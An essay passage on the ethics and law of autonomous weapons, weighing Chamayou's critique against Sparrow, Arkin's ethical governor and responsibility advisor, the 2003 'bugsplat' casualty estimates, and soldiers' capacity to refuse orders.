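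Landmines complicate this argument. A mine goes off without anyone pulling a trigger and kills a person whom nobody selected, yet no one needs to call the mine a combatant. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines under the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, but according to Arkin and colleagues, people condemn these mines for being unable to tell soldiers from civilians, so the difficulty is not in working out who is responsible.

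Automatic missile defences are closer to robots, because they select what to shoot at. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman list Patriot, Israel's Iron Dome, and Phalanx, a gun that defends ships. Operators switch these systems on and can override them. Sparrow would call Phalanx automatic but not autonomous. He reserves "autonomous" for weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, people remain unsure what they will attack and why. If he is right, a weapon that fires itself raises a legal problem only when it makes choices that armies used to leave to a soldier's judgment.

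*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) starts from Chamayou's premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. The duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians is mainly about how people use weapons, so a court could ask whether a commander used the robot lawfully without having to decide what the robot is. MacIntosh (2017) also sees little that is philosophically new here, since morality and law already regulate how people delegate tasks to agents that nobody directly controls. He makes an exception for the limits of robot technology, which affect when delegating is responsible.

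That exception is large. If a commander is to be responsible for the robot's conduct, he or she has to decide in advance much of what a soldier would judge on the spot, such as whether a man on the ground is wounded or waiting in ambush. So the objection about legal status is weaker than Chamayou thinks, but it leads to a harder question about responsibility.

### Who answers for a war crime

If a robot commits a war crime, Chamayou expects everyone involved to blame someone else. The general can say that he never ordered this attack and no longer controlled the robot. The state is liable as the robot's owner, but it can allege a manufacturing defect and blame the manufacturer, who can blame the programmers. The only one left to blame is the robot itself. Chamayou recalls a pig in Calvados, Normandy, that was condemned in 1386 for killing a child, and he thinks punishing a robot would make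 as much sense as hitting the furniture.

He adds that the only person anyone could directly identify as the cause of the death would be the victim, who set off the machine by moving the wrong way. This is true of the immediate cause, but investigators could also find out who launched the robot. Chamayou does not really believe that nobody is responsible, since his opening thesis was that powerful people work hard to make themselves forgettable. He calls the arrangement a factory of irresponsibility, in which war crimes turn into industrial accidents.

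Philosophers usually mean something stronger by a responsibility gap. They mean a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, because no one controlled or could foresee what the machine did. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004, writing about machines that learn from their surroundings and so become unpredictable even to their makers. Sparrow applied it to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an aircraft with no pilot deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. As Simpson and Müller set out the argument, he considers three possible culprits:

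- The designers built the robot to learn and to act in ways they had not scripted, so they could not control or predict what it did.
- The commander is responsible for the orders, but not for a subordinate's failure to follow them.
- The robot cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. A robot that could suffer would probably be a moral agent whose life mattered, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would then save nothing.

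Sparrow concluded that armies must not use such weapons, because the laws of war require someone to be responsible for each killing. By 2016 he was less sure, and suspected that the argument applied only to weapons with a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons would have.

Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist. When two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, no one was fully responsible, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for the killings by children he abducted and armed, because he gave weapons to people who were not competent to use them. Someone who sends out an unreliable robot is responsible in the same way. This seems right if the commander has reason to distrust the robot, but it is less clear if the robot has passed every test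 and then does something terrible.

For that case, Simpson and Müller use an analogy from engineering. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Robots might likewise kill one civilian for every hundred combatants without anyone deserving blame, provided that regulators had set a fair standard and everyone had met it. Someone might still owe compensation. Simpson and Müller regard this as the ordinary ethics of technology, whereas Chamayou sees a crime relabelled as an accident. Their analogy does answer his chain of excuses, since someone can still be to blame when there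 are several possible culprits.

To convict someone, a criminal court needs more than a possible culprit. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) observes that the debate over regulating autonomous weapons has renewed interest in individual criminal responsibility. Responsibility is easier to assign when the crime is deliberate. Under the common-law doctrine of innocent agency, which IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses, someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is guilty of it, and a court could extend the doctrine to someone who uses a robot.

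It is harder to assign responsibility for attacks that nobody intended. In *War torts*, Crootof imagines a robot sinking a cruise ship or destroying a village although no one acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case existing international law makes no one criminally liable. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) looks at command responsibility, under which superiors answer for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It concludes that commanders would usually escape liability, as would most programmers and manufacturers. There may not even be a subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for, since, as *War torts* points out, a robot cannot at present act intentionally or recklessly. Crootof would make states liable for serious violations even when no individual is guilty, so victims might get compensation although nobody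 would go to prison.

### The responsibility advisor

Arkin and colleagues tried to deal with the problem before the robot leaves the base. Their responsibility advisor is a program that makes a named operator accept responsibility for a mission. In the prototype, the operator goes through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, and a server checks them.
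2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a superior has already approved.
3. The program shows each obligation to fire in plain language, one at a time. The operator must click to acknowledge it, and then sees related cases from the news, with the relevant laws of war.
4. The program shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator must accept those too.
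5. The operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

In the full design, the explanations must show why the mission is militarily necessary, how the robot will identify combatants, and how it will keep its response proportionate. The team also assigns responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who turn them into code.

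This is a reasonable reply to Chamayou's chain of excuses. Since the governor permits attacks only on what the mission's orders require, an operator who has approved those orders one by one can hardly claim to have given none. The reply to Sparrow is weaker. A signature shows who agreed to take the blame, but it doesn't show that blaming them is fair if the robot does something they could not foresee. The blame may also fall on the most junior person involved, because only the operator signs in the prototype, although the fault might lie with a superior who approved the mission or a programmer who mistranslated a rule.

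The team tested whether the advisor was feasible by having one experimenter pretend to be an inexperienced user on two missions. In the cemetery mission from the governor's demonstration, the advisor displayed the correct advice, which was to attack the enemy but not near cultural property. The other mission came from a video called "Apache Rules the Night", in which a helicopter crew fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, kills two, and is then told to kill the wounded third. For this mission the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners. The test showed that the program displayed the right text, but not whether real operators would read it, understand it or change their minds because of it. People who must click through many warnings often stop reading them. The team said that it was still studying whether the advisor made users more likely to obey the law, and that expecting the advisor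 to solve every problem of responsibility would be naïve.

Arkin and colleagues also answered Matthias, who had accepted that people can check and correct a machine whose facts and rules are stored in readable symbols. They therefore excluded machine learning that produces no readable rules from the ethical components. The one component that adapts, the ethical adaptor, may change the constraints only between missions, and the operator must hear about each change before the next mission. For a governor like theirs, this largely closes Matthias's responsibility gap, because someone can read every rule before the robot leaves.

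The operator's signature does not close the responsibility gap for systems that learn. If the target-recognition software learned from examples, like the model in the Army's tank test, an operator can approve the rule "attack tanks" without being able to inspect what the model will count as a tank. When the model mistakes a wreck for a working tank, the governor will have followed every rule the operator signed for. The operator might still be to blame for trusting a poorly tested model, but that is Simpson and Müller's answer, which depends on testing rather than on the signature.

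### Speed cameras and speed limiters

Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, think critics care too much about finding someone to prosecute. In a passage Chamayou quotes, they warn that devotion to individual criminal liability could block the development of machines that would, if they worked, reduce harm to civilians. Anderson, introducing the paper on Opinio Juris, explained that automation advances bit by bit and that regulation should adapt just as gradually. Chamayou concludes that Anderson and Waxman have chosen ethical robots over criminal justice.

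If the robots did save many civilians, it would be hard to justify giving them up, and letting those civilians die, so that courts could try someone. But whether the robots save civilians may depend on the threat of a trial. Commanders and manufacturers who face no penalty for a bad robot have less reason to test it properly or to withdraw it when it fails. Holding states liable would keep some of that pressure, though the people making the decisions would feel it less.

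Chamayou compares the ethical robot to a car with a speed limiter. Speed cameras and fines punish drivers after they break the law, whereas a limiter is supposed to stop them from breaking it. Defenders of ethical robots therefore ask why anyone should worry about culprits once crimes are impossible, though Arkin himself does not promise that they will be. Chamayou points out that the comparison fails when something goes wrong, because the police can still charge the driver of a car with a limiter, but the robot has no one on board. Arkin's advisor designates someone to be responsible in the driver's place, but with the human out of the loop, that person's part is over before the robot chooses a target.

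## Who sets the robot's limits and who can refuse an order

Under Arkin's scheme, someone other than the operator who signs for a mission has already chosen how much civilian harm the robot will accept. Chamayou thinks the people who make such choices matter more than either the operator or the robot. In his view, the usual debate obscures their role by focusing only on whether humans or machines will be in control.

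Chamayou finds this question in both the hopes and the fears about robots. Either the machine is the obedient extension of a human master or, as in *The Terminator* (1984), it breaks free and turns on its makers. Both stories assume an all-powerful individual who keeps or loses control, and Chamayou replies that no pilot ever had that kind of control. He quotes the German critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote between the world wars about the pilot of a single aircraft loaded with chemical bombs. Such a pilot holds powers over citizens' light, air and life that thousands of office managers share in peacetime, but only on behalf of his superior, the state, which Benjamin calls gravely ill. Replacing the pilot with a robot would therefore remove an unreliable link between a government and its weapons.

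Chamayou's example of control passing to senior officers comes from Singer's *Wired for War* (2009). A four-star general spent hours in his office watching live video from a Predator drone, then personally telephoned the order to strike and told the pilot what kind of bomb to use. Singer worried that generals who do this neglect their own jobs. He found that drones had so far moved decisions up the ranks, although military theorists had expected networked weapons to move them down. Chamayou concludes that junior operators are losing control to their superiors, and that full automation would take this further.

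The general's behaviour is weak evidence for that last step. He could interfere because the drone was remote-controlled and sent him pictures, and he could direct only one strike at a time. An autonomous weapon might not need a video link. Chamayou needs a different argument to show that it would still concentrate power, and he takes one from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

### Choosing the numbers

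Sharkey, a fierce opponent of autonomous weapons, points out that someone has to choose values and definitions before any program can apply its rules. An instruction to attack only lawful targets requires a definition of "target", and a rule on proportionality requires a number for how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies. The law sets no such number, and Sharkey knows of no objective way to measure disproportionate suffering. Chamayou compares the calculation to adding apples and pears.

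Chamayou calls the choice of a value in the robots' program a decision about the decision. The official who sets the value decides every attack the robots make until someone changes it, while a commander who orders an attack decides only that one. Chamayou likens setting the value to signing a death warrant that can be copied without end.

In Arkin's prototype, much can depend on one number. In the convoy demonstration, a single military necessity level covered all the targets in the mission area. The table shows what the published program would do with its first choice of weapon, the GBU-12 bomb, if someone changed only that level. The second column is the original scene, with the deaths in the taxi counted as low harm. The third is a hypothetical scene in which the convoy is parked so close to the apartment building that the bomb would cause high civilian harm from any release point.

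| Military necessity | Original scene | Convoy beside the apartment building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bomb rejected | Bomb rejected |
| 2 | Bomb permitted | Bomb rejected |
| 5 | Bomb permitted, from the same point as at 2 | Bomb permitted |

When the program rejects the bomb, it tries the missiles. Raising the level to 5 makes no difference in the original scene, because the program still looks for the least harmful release point before it checks the harm table. But it matters a great deal beside the apartment building, where the level was the residents' only protection. The same would be true for every convoy the drone met on that mission.

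Who counts as a target also depends on the recognition threshold. If the robot's confidence scores are accurate, a threshold of 0.9 allows it to target people with up to a one-in-ten chance of not being combatants. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises that maximum to three in ten, without any change to the rule against attacking civilians.

Arkin's program calculates the value of "Minimum Carnage", which starts at infinity and falls whenever the search finds a less harmful point to release the weapon. Chamayou mistakenly asks what value it will have, as if an officer would type it in. His objection applies instead to the harm table, because somebody would have to replace its hypothetical values.

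Human commanders also face the problem of comparing unlike things, and they too work under limits that their superiors set. With the robot, however, someone has to settle the matter before seeing the case. A soldier may notice that a badly written order makes no sense for the particular building in front of him, but the governor has no way to detect this. A single setting can also make every robot more cautious. If a defence ministry fixed the necessity level at 1, no robot would use any weapon expected to harm civilians, even when an angry human crew would have fired. Sharkey's argument shows that the number of civilians robots kill would depend heavily on a choice made in an office, not that robots would kill more civilians than soldiers do. Arkin's case against frightened and vengeful soldiers has no bearing on that choice.

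### The "bugsplat" strikes of 2003

Chamayou tells a story from the invasion of Iraq to show how officials make such choices. American planners used a program nicknamed "bugsplat" to estimate how many civilians an air strike would kill. It predicted that 22 of the planned strikes would each kill more than 30 civilians. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, supposedly told his staff to go ahead with all 22 when he saw the results.

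Chamayou has this story third-hand, from a newspaper column that quotes the journalist Allan Nairn. He also cites a Washington Post report, which The Seattle Times ran as *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003). That report came out in February 2003, before the war began, so it cannot confirm the story. According to the report, planners used to draw a circle around a target to show the reach of a bomb. Bugsplat took into account the bomb, the aircraft, its altitude and the terrain, and within five to ten minutes produced an irregular blob that looked like a squashed insect. If the blob covered civilians, planners could try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or another angle of attack.

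Two later accounts support the core of the story but not its details. Gordon (2003) reported in The New York Times article *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* on a briefing by the allied air commander, General Michael Moseley. Commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved. A senior official at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, gave different figures in Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*. He described a list of 24 to 28 targets with high estimates of civilian harm, which officers briefed up to President Bush. He said that American forces hit 20 of them. Moseley and the official may have been counting different things. Neither account contains the number 22 or Franks's remark, so the quotation is best treated as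 unconfirmed. The threshold of 30 and the approvals by senior officials are much better supported.

Rumsfeld had to decide on a strike expected to kill 31 civilians, but not on one expected to kill 29. The program itself did not block any strikes, so the threshold was also not a limit in the sense of Arkin's harm table.

Arkin blames atrocities on soldiers who lose control in the confusion of battle, but Chamayou points out that in this episode nobody lost control or had to break a rule. Senior people approved the deaths in advance, by a regular procedure. He thinks atrocity now usually takes this form, with officials defining the terms of the law more and more to suit themselves until it no longer restrains them. General Charles Dunlap, an Air Force lawyer, confirmed to The Seattle Times that international law does not require commanders to call off an attack merely because they expect it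 to kill civilians, since the military advantage can outweigh the deaths.

The rest of the air war only partly fits this lesson. After investigating in Iraq for a month, Human Rights Watch concluded that the estimates had mostly worked well for targets planned in advance, and that most bombing had done little harm to civilians. Planners had begun with more than 11,000 aim points, then dropped many and changed the plans for others to reduce harm. The worst results came from 50 hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. The four that Human Rights Watch examined killed 42 civilians. For some of the leadership strikes, Central Command had made no adequate estimate because it thought there was no time. It had located some leaders by their satellite phones, which gave positions accurate only to within 100 metres.

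Arkin could fairly say that civilians died where planners skipped the calculation or used bad data, and that a governor would at least have required the calculation. But he could not blame these deaths on soldiers' rage or fear, because hunting Iraqi leaders from the air was a policy, and Central Command kept to it through 50 failures.

### Central control and responsibility

Chamayou says that nobody will have to answer for a robot's war crimes, but also that automation puts the power to kill in the hands of a few people at the top. These claims seem to conflict, because if one official chose the number that governs every attack, that official should be easy to identify.

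The two claims are compatible if they concern different deaths. Suppose the harm table allows low civilian harm, and the robot kills two people in a taxi as the table permits. The official who approved the table accepted such deaths in advance, but a court may find no crime because the law sets no number that the official exceeded. Now suppose the robot mistakes a school bus for an army truck. The official can reasonably say that the table never allowed for that. This second kind of case produces the chain of excuses and, if nobody could have foreseen the mistake, perhaps a true responsibility gap. Chamayou is therefore wrong to suggest that responsibility simply dissolves, since in the first case we know who decided and lack only a law that condemns the decision.

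Specifying the limits can even make responsibility clearer. Dunlap told The Seattle Times that programs like bugsplat would leave a record of the options commanders had, and so make them more accountable than ever. He said commanders who depart from the program's advice "will need to be able to explain themselves later on". Such a record is useful against a reckless commander, but it also gives officers an excuse for following the program, since only those who depart from it have to explain themselves. If the program's numbers are too permissive, the record will show only that everyone complied.

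To be useful, a record must also be open to someone outside the chain of command. The public knows about Rumsfeld's approvals because a general described them to a reporter after the main fighting. Arkin's responsibility advisor could improve on this with a small change, by requiring a signature not only from the operator but also from whoever filled in the harm table and set the recognition thresholds. An inspector or a parliamentary committee could then ask that person why "medium" harm was acceptable.

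### Soldiers who refuse

Even with every signature in place, the robots would do what the people at the top had decided. Chamayou sees the greatest danger in robots that never disobey, not in the disobedient ones science fiction warns about.

He illustrates the point with an anecdote about July 1830, when an insurrection in Paris was driving Charles X from the throne. The king's son, the Duke of Angoulême, orders an aide to have the barricades destroyed. Told that insurgents are defending them, he orders the National Guard to fire on the insurgents. When the Guard refuses, he orders the army to fire on the Guard. When the army also refuses, he orders someone to fire on the army, but nobody is left to do it. The story works because a king's orders have no effect once enough people stop carrying them out. It comes from a book published in 1868 and sounds more like a joke than a record of what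 was said.

Chamayou develops this into an argument that a state depends on the bodies of its subjects. The frontispiece of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) shows a giant sovereign whose body is made up of his subjects' bodies. A century earlier, Étienne de La Boétie had asked the subjects of a tyrant where he got so many eyes to spy on them, if not from them. If rulers have only the eyes and hands that their subjects lend them, the subjects can take them back. Hannah Arendt concluded that even the harshest government needs some people's support and cannot survive on violence alone. The one exception she allowed was an army of robots, which would remove the human factor completely and let one man destroy anyone he liked by pressing a button.

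Chamayou thinks governments are working towards that exception. Arkin lists human failings that robots would correct, but he leaves out the human capacity to disobey, which has sometimes protected civilians when the law did not. Human Rights Watch similarly warned in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Chamayou cites, that a dictator could turn emotionless robots on his own people without fearing that they would change sides. Chamayou ends his book with a 1973 article from *Science for the People*, a magazine run by American scientists who opposed the Vietnam War. Its editors argued that remote warfare was a sign of weakness. They said the government had turned to air power because it could no longer trust its army, and was now looking for machines because the public would no longer accept its wars.

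Arkin, however, said in an interview that robots would not always follow orders, and that a robot must be able to refuse one that it judges unethical. His governor does refuse some attacks, such as the one on the funeral in the cemetery. Chamayou replies that what Arkin calls ethics is only the law on how to fight, converted into software. The soldiers in his anecdote refused because of what they were being asked to defend, without consulting the laws of war. A robot cannot question what it is asked to defend.

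If the duke had ordered a robot with Arkin's governor to attack an unarmed crowd in Paris in 1830, the governor should have classified the people as noncombatants and stopped the robot from firing. Arkin's reply covers that case as long as the duke's officials had not changed the definition of a combatant. The armed men behind the barricades would probably have counted as combatants, and the governor would have let the robot attack them if they were not near a hospital or a church and its orders obliged it to attack. A programmer could add a rule against firing on fellow citizens, but the government that owned the robots could remove it, and would have most reason to do so during an uprising.

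However, soldiers usually obey. Governments have found plenty of men willing to shoot into crowds, and the soldiers and marines in the 2006 survey were often unwilling even to report a comrade who had killed a civilian. Moral objections can also come late. In Chamayou's transcript, the sensor operator in the Nevada drone crew says he would not personally be comfortable shooting at the people on his screen, but by then 26 minutes have passed since the helicopters opened fire.

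Soldiers' refusal to obey orders is a poor safeguard for civilians in an ordinary war, where Arkin's governor might well do better. It matters more as a safeguard against rulers, because doubt about whether soldiers will obey can be enough to deter a government from firing on its own people. Robots would remove that doubt. Arkin's proposal to keep autonomous weapons for intense wars between states would avoid the problem if governments kept to it, but Chamayou doubts that military machines stay abroad. In 2012, American border police planned to buy a surveillance balloon called Kestrel after testing it for a month on the Mexican border, and a sheriff's office north of Houston that had bought a small drone said it was open to arming it with tear gas, rubber bullets or Tasers.

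Chamayou exaggerates how independent a robot army would make its owner. As his own opening thesis implies, a state with robot soldiers still needs people to repair, update and supply them. Jeangène Vilmer (2014) reports in *An Ideology of the Drone* that running just four Reaper drones takes about 160 people on the ground. Any of these people could refuse to work. But there would be fewer of them than soldiers in an army, a ruler could choose them carefully and pay them well, and none of them would have to look at the crowd. They might also have to refuse before knowing what the robots would be used for.

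### A tool for any purpose

Jeangène Vilmer, who teaches ethics and the law of war to French officer cadets, thinks Chamayou has confused a weapon with a policy. His review deals with remote-controlled drones, not autonomous ones. He argues that *A Theory of the Drone* is really about the CIA's programme of targeted killings, which the agency could have carried out with aircraft, commandos or poison. Other countries have used drones differently. French surveillance drones in Libya found fighters who were firing rockets into inhabited areas, and Britain bought armed Reapers without copying the American programme. American policy also changed while the drone stayed the same, and strikes in Pakistan fell from 122 in 2010 to 48 in 2012.

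Much of this is right, and the argument from specification supports it. The same governor can be set to level 1 or level 5 to carry out different policies, so someone who objects to the level should campaign to change it.

Chamayou would answer that tools also change what people decide to do with them, an idea he took from Weil. For example, officials told The Seattle Times that Bugsplat's more exact estimates could embolden commanders to order bigger bombs than before. A bigger bomb need not kill more civilians if the estimate is correct, but a program meant to limit harm would still have changed what commanders were willing to try. Jeangène Vilmer himself quotes a similar warning from Michael Walzer, who accepts some drone strikes but thinks that, because the technology is so good, the criteria for using it "are likely to be steadily relaxed".

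The defence that a weapon is only a tool is weakest on the question of refusal. A tool serves good and bad ends equally well, whereas some soldiers will refuse to serve some of the bad ones. If robots replace soldiers, this neutrality is what Chamayou objects to. Jeangène Vilmer also argues that the drone is not a specifically American or capitalist weapon. He points out that 87 countries already had drones when he was writing, that Iran was supplying them to the Syrian government, and that China might one day use them for targeted killings in Tibet or Xinjiang. This is good evidence for his claim, but it also extends Chamayou's worry about obedient robots beyond the United States, to governments that no election can remove and that have more reason to fear their own soldiers.
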